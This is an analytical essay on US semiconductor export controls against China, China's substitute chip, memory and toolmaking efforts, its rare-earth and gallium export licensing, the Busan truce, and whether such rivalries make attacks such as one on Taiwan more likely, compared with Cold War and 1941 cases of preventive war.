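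People familiar with the Chinese memory maker CXMT put it three to five years behind its main competitors. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian account of a Reuters investigation, reports that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, the fifth generation of high-bandwidth memory, meets specifications, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean leader SK Hynix. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performs more like the previous generation. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports that Alibaba and the chip designer Cambricon are testing the first batches and that CXMT plans to expand production in 2027.

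Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) ranks China's CXMT as the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month. But as of late November 2026, no Chinese firm could make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and the United States does not allow Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron to sell it to China. Huawei has used a stockpile of older South Korean HBM and now says it has its own design, but has not said who manufactures it. Memory may therefore limit China's output of AI chips even if SMIC's yields improve.

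#### Other chipmaking tools

Chinese toolmakers do best in etching, which removes material from a wafer, and deposition, which adds thin layers to it. CSIS reports that they supply about 40 percent of the domestic market for these tools. Naura, which has the widest product range of the toolmakers, reportedly supplies 60 percent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Its rival AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers in use at the end of 2024. Repeated patterning has increased demand for both companies' tools because it involves so much etching and deposition.

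In late 2025 officials began to expect factories to buy at least half of the tools for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. No written rule has appeared, but *Innovation under Pressure* cites industry sources who say the authorities usually reject proposals below that level. They make exceptions, especially for advanced factories, where Chinese alternatives may not exist.

### Managing with weaker or fewer chips

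Chinese AI companies cannot wait for SMIC and CXMT to catch up, so they have tried to get more from the chips available. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, uses optical links to join 384 Ascend 910C processors so tightly that they can work almost as one computer. SemiAnalysis estimated that it could perform about 300 million billion operations a second, compared with 180 million billion for an Nvidia system with 72 much stronger chips. Huawei's system thus has about 1.7 times the performance of Nvidia's, but it needs more than five times as many processors and about four times as much electricity.

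China has plenty of electricity but is short of AI chips. Its large clusters make up for weaker processors by using more of them, which puts more pressure on SMIC's factories and the supply of memory. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each had 384 processors, that would be at least 384,000 in total. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. But Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, admits that the company cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers.

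Better training methods also reduce the need for compute. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each word fragment. The formula 6ND counts only the parameters in use, so V3 needed about one-eighteenth as many operations as a model of the same size that used them all. The real saving is smaller, because that model would probably have learned more from the same text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. American companies can copy such methods and apply them with many more chips, so the methods help China but may not close its gap with the United States.

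#### Foreign data centres and smuggling

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's total AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The November 2026 rules target this practice by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and by making data centres check their customers more carefully.

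Smugglers buy chips for a supposed customer in another country and then send them on to China. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a case in which American prosecutors allege that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers onto dummies, which would stay behind to satisfy inspectors. The authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a large Nvidia customer, of diverting chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. His claim is unconfirmed, and even if it is true, the companies could have rented the chips abroad instead of using smuggled ones.

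#### Distillation

In distillation, a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the company having to repeat all the experiments that produced them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic, another American AI company, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

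Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved. Distillation leaves the imitator dependent on the leader, because it works best when someone else has already built a better model. It also does not provide the compute a company needs to run its models for customers.

### How far behind China remains

Chinese companies now supply about half of China's AI chips. The market research firm TrendForce projected a 50 percent share for 2026, and in July *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that the share had passed 50 percent. Huawei says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Xu concedes they are less powerful.

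A rising domestic market share can make replacement look more successful than it is. Suppose a country buys 2 million AI chips a year, 400,000 of them domestic. If domestic production doubles to 800,000 and imports halve to 800,000, the domestic share rises from 20 to 50 percent even though the country buys a fifth fewer chips. Market share is also a poor guide to how companies use the chips. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users.

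*Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have a total of 14.3 million AI processors at the end of 2025. It gives China's total as both 4.6 and 4.8 million, but the categories it lists add up to 4.6 million, of which 1.9 million were domestic Ascends and the rest weakened Nvidia chips. The United States would therefore have about three times as many processors, and more than nine times as much compute if its average chip were also three times as powerful. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres, which would narrow the gap, but it also assumes deliveries of Nvidia's H20 that the United States interrupted in 2025.

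Chinese models are closer to their American rivals than these figures suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. One reason may be that a follower needs less compute than a leader, because it can read published research, learn which approaches worked and distil from existing models. Another, according to CSIS, is that a country needs only one or two companies with enough compute to compete. CSIS judged that China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 processors, as large as the biggest American clusters at the time.

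### Have the controls worked?

*Innovation under Pressure* argues that the controls have failed because they gave Chinese toolmakers customers and experience that decades of industrial policy had not, and cost American toolmakers sales that could have paid for further research. One industry insider calls the switch to Chinese tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history." CSIS's study of localization concludes more mildly that the advantage the controls gave the United States may be temporary. Chinese state media agree. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports record revenue at SMIC and quotes observers who expect replacement to continue whether or not Washington relaxes the rules.

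*Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that the controls will matter more over time. A country can assemble 100,000 processors from stockpiles, downgraded imports and low-yield factories, but not several million. On this view, good Chinese models in 2025 or 2026 do not prove that the controls have failed, because the controls can only be properly judged once training requires far more compute.

For now, the evidence better supports the view that the controls are holding China back. Its companies still prefer Nvidia chips for training, go abroad to get them, and cannot buy enough Ascends at home. Chinese toolmakers have made progress, but mostly in equipment for older chips and for steps other than lithography. It is harder to say whether the delay was worthwhile. If AI's most important advances come in the next few years, the United States may gain a great deal from slowing China now, even if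 China has a complete supply chain by 2035. If they come later, the United States may have gained only a brief advantage and created a strong competitor.

CNews reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese firms raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026, and it blames shortages and American sanctions for the high cost of memory. But the AI boom made memory scarce everywhere in 2026, so prices would probably have risen somewhat without the controls. The difference between what Chinese and American companies pay for comparable memory would be better evidence of the controls' effect.

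Stronger evidence that the controls were losing their force would be a model close to the American frontier that a Chinese company had trained entirely on domestic chips, if outsiders could verify it. HBM yields near those of SK Hynix, or advanced chips from a factory without ASML machines, would also suggest this. The November 2026 rules could provide another test. If they cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and Chinese models then fall further behind, overseas compute was probably hiding the effect of the earlier controls. If the gap stays the same, Chinese companies either need less compute than American policymakers believed or have found other ways to get it.

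## China's mineral controls, bargaining and the question of Taiwan

China could not replace American chips and tools quickly, so it also looked for ways to make the controls harm the United States. It began in December 2022 by asking the World Trade Organization (WTO) to rule against them. The United States replied that the controls were a matter of national security, which the WTO had no right to review. A Chinese victory would have changed little, because the WTO's appeals body had been unable to hear cases since 2019, so the United States could have blocked the ruling by appealing.

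In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review. The regulator told operators of important infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. China could do without them because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea sold similar chips. But the measure hurt only one company, and Washington tightened the chip controls five months later.

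On 1 August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in radar, fast electronics and infrared lenses. This was a stronger form of counter-coercion because China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, so American buyers had few other suppliers.

| Date | Chinese measure | American action it followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Complaint to the WTO | Chip controls of October 2022 |
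| May 2023 | Restrictions on Micron | The same controls |
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | The same controls, which Japan and the Netherlands were joining |
| December 2024 | Near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | New tariffs |
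| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, refining technology and some foreign trade | A wider trade blacklist |

Not all of these measures were responses to the chip controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that observers widely saw the December 2024 ban as retaliation for new limits on chip technology. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) describes the April 2025 licences, which did the most damage, as retaliation for President Donald Trump's tariffs.

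### How the licences work

To export a controlled mineral, a company in China applies to the Ministry of Commerce and names the foreign customer and the intended use. The ministry has 45 working days to decide and can ask for more documents. The government can therefore cause a shortage without announcing a ban, favour one country's buyers over another's, and relax the pressure later without seeming to back down. Officials also learn from the applications which foreign companies depend on each mineral.

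The ministry's notice of December 2024 set stricter rules for some exports. It banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The ministry would normally refuse licences to sell gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American customer, and would examine graphite sales more closely. Anyone in another country who passed such goods on to the United States would also be liable under Chinese law.

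China's rules of October 2025 borrowed two methods from the United States, whose chip controls of October 2022 had covered foreign factories and American personnel. According to UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月*, a Taiwanese news report, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods from one foreign country to another. Chinese citizens and companies would need permission to help a foreign rare-earth mine, refinery or magnet factory.

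### Why refining matters more than ore

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, several of which are used in the strong permanent magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. They are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate, because they occur together and are chemically similar. A refinery dissolves the ore and mixes the solution with a solvent that absorbs one element slightly more readily than another. If each round of mixing raises the ratio of one element to the other by 50 percent, an equal mixture needs about 17 perfect rounds to reach 99.9 percent purity, because 1.5¹⁷ is nearly 1,000. Real rounds are imperfect and the ore contains many elements, so a refinery may need hundreds of rounds.

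The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 percent, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These shares suggest that about a third of China's refined output came from ore mined elsewhere. For years Mountain Pass, a mine in California, sent most of its output to China. Supplies of gallium and germanium also depend on refining, since producers recover them mainly as by-products of aluminium and zinc.

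Foreign investors have good reason to hesitate before building refineries. A high price outside China would make a new plant profitable, but Beijing can lower the price at any time by issuing more licences. On the Trivium China Podcast's *China’s Critical Minerals Off Switch Isn’t As Ironclad As Washington Thinks*, the geographer Jessica DiCarlo discusses how price swings have caused Western projects to fail and suggests that China's real advantage may be guaranteed buyers. Japan has been trying to diversify its suppliers since China cut it off during a territorial dispute in 2010. Quartz's *There's a fragile trade war truce* reported that, fifteen years later, Japan still bought 60 percent of its rare earths from China.

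### Prices and shipments

The April 2025 licence requirements quickly hurt American carmakers, which use rare-earth magnets in many small motors and sensors. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week that May. In June the two governments agreed on a deal to restore supplies, but CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* warned that the deal would probably be temporary. Aerospace companies ran short of yttrium, which they use in engine alloys and heat-resistant coatings. Makers of chips, chipmaking equipment and gas turbines also need it.

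By November 2026 a tonne of yttrium cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China, according to price data cited in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026). The Russian news site 72news reports that foreign buyers paid 20 times the Chinese price for dysprosium, 12 times for gallium and 8 times for terbium. These gaps are strong evidence that the licences restrict supply. If traders could export freely, they would buy in China and sell abroad until the prices converged.

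However, the price gap is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose a jet engine needs one kilogram of yttrium, which costs about $9 in China and $1,150 in Europe. Both sums are trivial beside the price of the engine, and the manufacturer would pay far more because it cannot finish the engine without yttrium. Yttrium prices are also based on very few sales. A pricing analyst quoted by Kern says that nobody knows how much is in warehouses and that a seller may suddenly offer 100 tonnes.

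China's shipments of rare-earth magnets to the United States did not recover after the two countries reached a broader truce at Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, compared the next six months with the same months in the previous four years. China exported 33.2 million kilograms of the magnets worldwide, well above the previous high of 28.3 million, but sent less to the United States than in any of those years. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reported that shipments to the United States in 2026 were 20 percent below their 2022–2024 average.

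Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) reports a much larger drop, with American rare-earth imports nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions, probably because this figure covers the materials themselves, while the others cover magnets. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* finds that the United States imported only traces of dysprosium and terbium even before the controls, because it mostly buys finished products that contain them. The 20 percent fall in magnets is therefore the better guide for most manufacturers, though the larger figure matters more to companies that need the raw material, such as coating makers.

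It is harder to say how much of the shortfall Beijing intended. DiCarlo points out that local officials and companies also influence what China mines and ships, and American tariffs may have reduced demand. But Japan's experience shows that Beijing can single out a country. In January 2026 it tightened controls on exports to Japan, after the Japanese prime minister spoke in parliament about a crisis over Taiwan. Yttrium shipments to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026, according to *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Shipments to Germany and South Korea rose.

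### What each side conceded at Busan

At the end of September 2025 the United States announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to foreign companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Stakes held by different blacklisted firms are added together, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company in which two such firms hold 30 and 20 percent. The rule would have affected thousands of Chinese companies. On 9 October China announced its broadest mineral controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

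Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October, and China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year and resume buying American soybeans. It soon also suspended the December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The White House said China would also issue general licences for these minerals and graphite, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, lowered some tariffs and dropped the one it had threatened. The Wire China (2025) concluded that the rare-earth restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls.

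China's mineral controls did not force Washington to withdraw the chip controls of October 2022. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, and it added no Chinese company to its main trade blacklist for more than a year. But in November 2026, a week after the two sides extended the truce, it moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The mineral controls seem to have been better at stopping some new restrictions than at removing old ones.

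The two governments also disagreed about what China had promised. In October 2025 Washington said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. After another summit in May 2026, the White House said only that China would address shortages. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interprets the new wording as implicit US acceptance of the licensing system.

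### What happened when the suspensions expired

China's Ministry of Commerce suspended the six October measures until 10 November 2026 in *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), the official notice of the truce. On 9 November 2026 it extended that suspension by two months, and in a notice dated 23 November it extended the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by the same period. The United States matched the first extension in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

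| Measure | Suspension was due to end | Suspension now ends |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | Never suspended | – |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military, December 2024 | Never suspended | – |
| Near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, December 2024 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Never suspended | – |
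| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, April 2025 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Six Chinese measures, October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| American Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

As of late November 2026, the governments had renewed the suspensions and had neither revived nor replaced the measures. The suspensions gave American buyers limited relief because they never covered yttrium, dysprosium or terbium, which need licences under the April 2025 rules. Gallium, which they did cover, also remained scarce. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* found that exports to the United States had not meaningfully resumed, and that the price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026.

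The truce did not stop China from retaliating over other disputes. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States and took measures against seven American companies. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a Japanese briefing, explains that China was responding to American restrictions on foreign telecommunications equipment and drones, and to a ban on imports from 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20 percent on China, and Beijing said it reserved the right to respond.

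Short suspensions are one way to cope with Fearon's commitment problem, because each government can restore its restrictions within weeks if the other cheats. But companies cannot plan around a truce that may end in January, so they have to keep looking for other suppliers.

### Why China turned down chips it could buy

While it bargained over restrictions, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. In July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to let sales of the H20 resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia said it could not. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed requiring chipmakers to add location tracking to exported AI chips.

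Industrial policy was probably a stronger motive. A company such as Alibaba benefits from buying the best chip available now. But if every company does that, Huawei loses the customers, revenue and software developers it needs to improve. Chinese toolmakers had the same problem before 2022. American officials made the danger of dependence obvious. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Washington had stopped H20 sales that April and could do so again.

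Refusing the chips may also have helped China in negotiations, because Washington could not expect much in return for a product that Beijing was telling companies to avoid. This is only an inference, and it is weakened by the fact that some H200s did get through and Chinese companies continued to rent Nvidia chips abroad. The pattern fits a government trying to protect domestic chipmakers' sales without stopping its best AI companies from training their models.

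H200 sales were small. ServerNews reports that they made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. That revenue was below $100 billion, so the sales were worth less than $1 billion, or fewer than about 33,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Huawei's "super-nodes" may contain more than ten times as many processors.

### Do the chip controls make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

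The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since October 2022, American rules have stopped TSMC from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese customers. Some analysts fear that this has removed one of China's reasons to keep the peace, because China would now lose less of its own chip supply by attacking Taiwan.

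The chip export controls reduce the harm China would suffer from a war over Taiwan, but probably only slightly. They cover only some chips, and Chinese manufacturers still buy many others from Taiwan for phones, computers and cars. Suppose a war would do China 1,000 units of harm, of which 100 come from losing Taiwanese chips. If the controls have already caused 20 of those 100, war would do 980 units of further harm, or 2 percent less. War would also threaten the supply of foreign machines, parts and chemicals that China's own chip factories still need.

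The argument is more worrying if China's aim is to deny the chips to the United States. A war that closed TSMC's factories would take away America's main source of AI processors, while China, already cut off from many of them, would lose less. China could end up worse off and still narrow the gap. An attack for this reason would be preventive in the sense used here. The evidence for such a motive is circumstantial, since it rests on America's dependence on TSMC rather than on any known Chinese plan. The incentive should weaken as TSMC's new factories in Arizona expand and China's own production grows.

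The usual reply is that China could never use the factories it captured. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. TSMC had an interest in making this claim, but China's experience supports it. Chinese chipmakers suffered in 2022 when they lost American engineers and servicing, even though they kept their buildings and machines. In a 2021 article in *Parameters*, a US Army journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed making certain that China could not use the factories by threatening to destroy them if it invaded.

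The prospect of unusable factories is a good reason not to invade Taiwan for TSMC. It does nothing to discourage an attack meant to deny TSMC's chips to the United States, and carrying out McKinney and Harris's threat would even help achieve that aim. It would also matter little to a government that wanted Taiwan for other reasons.

China's record suggests that its actions toward Taiwan respond mainly to the island's political status rather than to chips. It shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, long before TSMC opened in 1987. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which permits "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted, does not mention chips. China held large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island, in April 2023, after Taiwan's president met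 the next speaker, and in May 2024, days after a new Taiwanese president took office. It held no comparable exercise in response to the chip controls of October 2022 or their extension a year later. In 2026, China restricted mineral exports to Japan to punish it for its remarks about Taiwan.

China wants Taiwan for reasons of sovereignty, but when it might attack depends more on whether it expects to win. An invasion fleet would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of water, possibly under fire from American and Japanese forces. CSIS ran a war game of such an invasion 24 times for a study published in 2023, and the invasion failed in most runs, with heavy losses on all sides. War games depend on their assumptions, and the Chinese military has grown since then, but China would lose far more in such a defeat than it has lost through the chip controls.

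Bargaining may also have given China some of what it wants without force. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of an article in the American magazine of that name, reports that since Busan the Trump administration has refrained from selling arms to Taiwan, sent fewer warships through the strait and cast doubt on whether it would help the island in a crisis. It is unclear how far China's mineral controls produced these concessions. The concessions could make an attack less likely by giving Beijing hope of peaceful gains, or more likely by persuading it that the United States would not fight.

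#### What the absence of an attack can tell us

China has not attacked Taiwan since the chip controls began, but no public evidence shows that its leaders considered attacking in response and decided against it. Historians can study American thinking in the 1950s through NSC 68 and NSC 5501, and the Soviet response to SDI through Kataev's papers. China's top political and military bodies have released no similar records about the chip controls. The leaders may have rejected the idea, put it off until the military is stronger, or never discussed it.

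Four years of peace are weak evidence about whether the controls have raised the risk of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack over four years would have been 4 percent without the controls, and that under one theory the controls doubled it to 8 percent. Peace was then 96 percent likely if the theory is wrong and 92 percent likely if it is right. Someone who initially gave the theory a 50 percent chance of being true should now give it about 49 percent.

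## Why none of the three powers used force

The United States, the Soviet Union and China each had several reasons not to attack, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Six explanations are worth testing: fear of nuclear retaliation, years of warning, cheap alternatives, a target too dispersed to destroy, a technological gap smaller than feared, and domestic groups that gained from the race.

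| Explanation | United States, 1957 | Soviet Union, 1983 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Likely, from a small Soviet force | Almost certain | Almost certain for a strike on the United States, less so for an attack on Taiwan |
| Years of warning | About two, by the Gaither panel's estimate | About seventeen, by the Velikhov commission's estimate | None; the main rules took effect within two weeks |
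| Cheap alternatives | Yes: dispersal, alert and Polaris | Yes: countermeasures | In part: rented chips and slow replacement |
| Target too dispersed | Bombers yes, missile sites no | Yes | No target whose loss would restore the supply |
| Gap smaller than feared | True, but nobody could show it yet | True, and Soviet scientists said so | Small for AI models, large for compute |
| Groups that gained from racing | Air Force, missile makers | Design bureaus | Huawei, toolmakers |

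### How the explanations hold up

Fear of nuclear retaliation could explain the restraint in all three cases. But other things can also hold a government back, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons.

Warning time matters only if a government can use it. Two years was long enough for the US Air Force to disperse its bombers, and seventeen years would have been long enough for Soviet engineers to design a new generation of missiles. China also did not attack, even though it had almost no warning. One reason may be that the chip controls harmed it gradually. A chip that a Chinese company bought in 2021 still worked in 2023, so the controls slowed China's growth in compute without shutting down the compute it already had.

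Dispersal only partly explains American restraint in 1957. The Soviet SS-6 depended on a few large launch sites, so American bombers could probably have wrecked the test range at Tyuratam and delayed the missile programme. But they could not have been sure of destroying the Soviet Union's bombers, which were then its means of retaliation.

A technological gap that is smaller than feared can restrain a government only if the government knows it is smaller. The Soviet leadership had the reassuring findings of Velikhov's commission. Eisenhower had only his suspicions about the official forecasts, so the absence of a real missile gap cannot explain what he did in 1957.

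The domestic explanation is the weakest. Missile makers and design bureaus wanted contracts, which helps to explain why governments raced as hard as they did, but does not show that these groups opposed an attack. The US Air Force profited from the missile race, but some of its officers favoured preventive war. In 1950 it suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for saying publicly that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to.

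### What restraint rested on in each case

In the inequality from the first section, q is the share of the loss that an attack would avert, m is the share that the best peaceful response would avert, and r is the added chance of nuclear retaliation. The values of all three terms made an attack less attractive in every case, but to different degrees.

After Sputnik, the United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union mainly because dispersed bombers and missile submarines could preserve its ability to retaliate at far less risk. It was better placed to attack than the Soviet Union was in 1983 or China was in 2022, because its nuclear force was much stronger than its rival's and Soviet missile sites were few and fragile.

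A high r alone would have been enough reason for the Soviet Union not to attack, since an attack would have exchanged a possible future danger for an almost certain nuclear war. The countermeasures (high m) and the scattered laboratories (low q) strengthened the case against attacking.

China's restraint is the hardest of the three to explain by its peaceful options, because its m was the lowest. But its q was also very low, because bombing an American chip designer or a Taiwanese factory would not have delivered any processors to Chinese companies. If China instead aimed to deny TSMC's chips to the United States, q would be higher, and restraint would depend on r and on what China would lose in a war over Taiwan.

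### Why three peaceful cases prove little

All three rivalries were between nuclear powers with cheap alternatives to force, and none has led to an attack so far. Without a similar case that lacked nuclear weapons, or a nuclear power that lacked cheap alternatives, we cannot tell whether either factor was decisive. The judgments above about m, q and r therefore come from reasoning about each government's situation, not from comparing outcomes.

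Three cases are also a very small sample. If half of all such rivalries led to an attack, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three cases. The sample may also suffer from survivorship bias, since a full nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

Four other decisions vary the conditions, although none is a perfect match.

| Government considering force | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Main alternative | What an attack had to achieve | Outcome |
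|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | No | Concessions in China | Capture oilfields and hold them | War |
| United States, 1963–1964 | Not yet | Deterrence | Destroy several sites, some perhaps unknown | No attack |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | Yes, a small force | Deterrence and border talks | Destroy several sites | No attack |
| Israel, 1981 | No | Pressure on Iraq's French suppliers | Destroy one reactor | Air strike |

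In the last three cases, the stronger or better-armed state considered attacking a weaker one to stop it from catching up. The potential attackers were ahead in the technology concerned, so they were not lagging powers. Only Japan was both weaker and losing ground.

### Japan's decision in 1941

In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and American oil shipments to Japan soon stopped. Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed similar measures. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Japan's navy expected the reserves to last about two years, or less if it had to fight. A programme to make synthetic oil, begun in 1937, was producing only a small part of its planned output.

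Japanese planners also expected their navy to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, because the United States had approved a huge shipbuilding programme in 1940. Few of them thought Japan could win a long war. The planners hoped to seize Southeast Asia quickly and defend it until the United States agreed to a settlement.

Japan had a peaceful option, because the United States was prepared to resume trade if Japan withdrew from China. This would probably have been a very good bargain for Japan's population, but its leaders considered withdrawal a defeat, so to them m was close to zero. Institutional pride made the choice harder. The navy had justified its budget for decades by the prospect of war with the United States, and its leaders were reluctant to admit that they could not win one.

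Japan could also expect the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies to be useful after an attack, even if the retreating Dutch damaged them, whereas China could not expect the same of TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The oil embargo was more urgent than the chip controls, because a navy that has burned its oil cannot sail, while a data centre can keep using its old processors. No state had nuclear weapons in 1941, so r was zero.

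These differences would all push toward the same outcome, so it is impossible to tell from Japan's decision alone which of them mattered most. But Japan went to war despite being weaker and having a poor chance of victory, so those conditions do not always prevent war.

### American and Soviet plans to strike China

In the early 1960s the United States considered using force to stop China from building its first nuclear weapon. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show how far the idea went. President Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the decade. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

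The Kennedy administration then considered acting without the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, suggested sending commandos with American transport. Kennedy wondered whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

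Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote two studies that weakened the case for an attack. In October 1963 he concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could reach China, but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, and China seemed to want the bomb mainly to deter attacks on itself. In April 1964 he found that destroying the known sites would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably then rebuild underground behind better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In terms of the inequality, Johnson argued that L was smaller than Kennedy believed and that q was low.

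On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that a Chinese nuclear test would be better than an unprovoked American attack. They were still willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Burr and Richelson think this effectively settled the matter. The approaching election and the president's wish to keep China out of the Vietnam War also counted against an attack. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

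The test showed that q had been even lower than the planners knew. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they suspected a reactor at Baotou of producing it. Radioactive debris from the explosion contained uranium instead. A plant at Lanzhou had been enriching uranium since January, although Robert Johnson had doubted it would ever be finished. A raid on the suspected reactor would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

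This episode is the best evidence that a power may hold back even when its target has no nuclear weapons. China had none, and the United States still held back, although the test is imperfect because American officials could not rule out a Soviet response. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, claimed in 1988 that the White House discussions were only talk, and documents released later proved him wrong. Since this planning took a quarter of a century to come to light, the lack of similar evidence from China since 2022 is very weak evidence that no such planning has taken place there.

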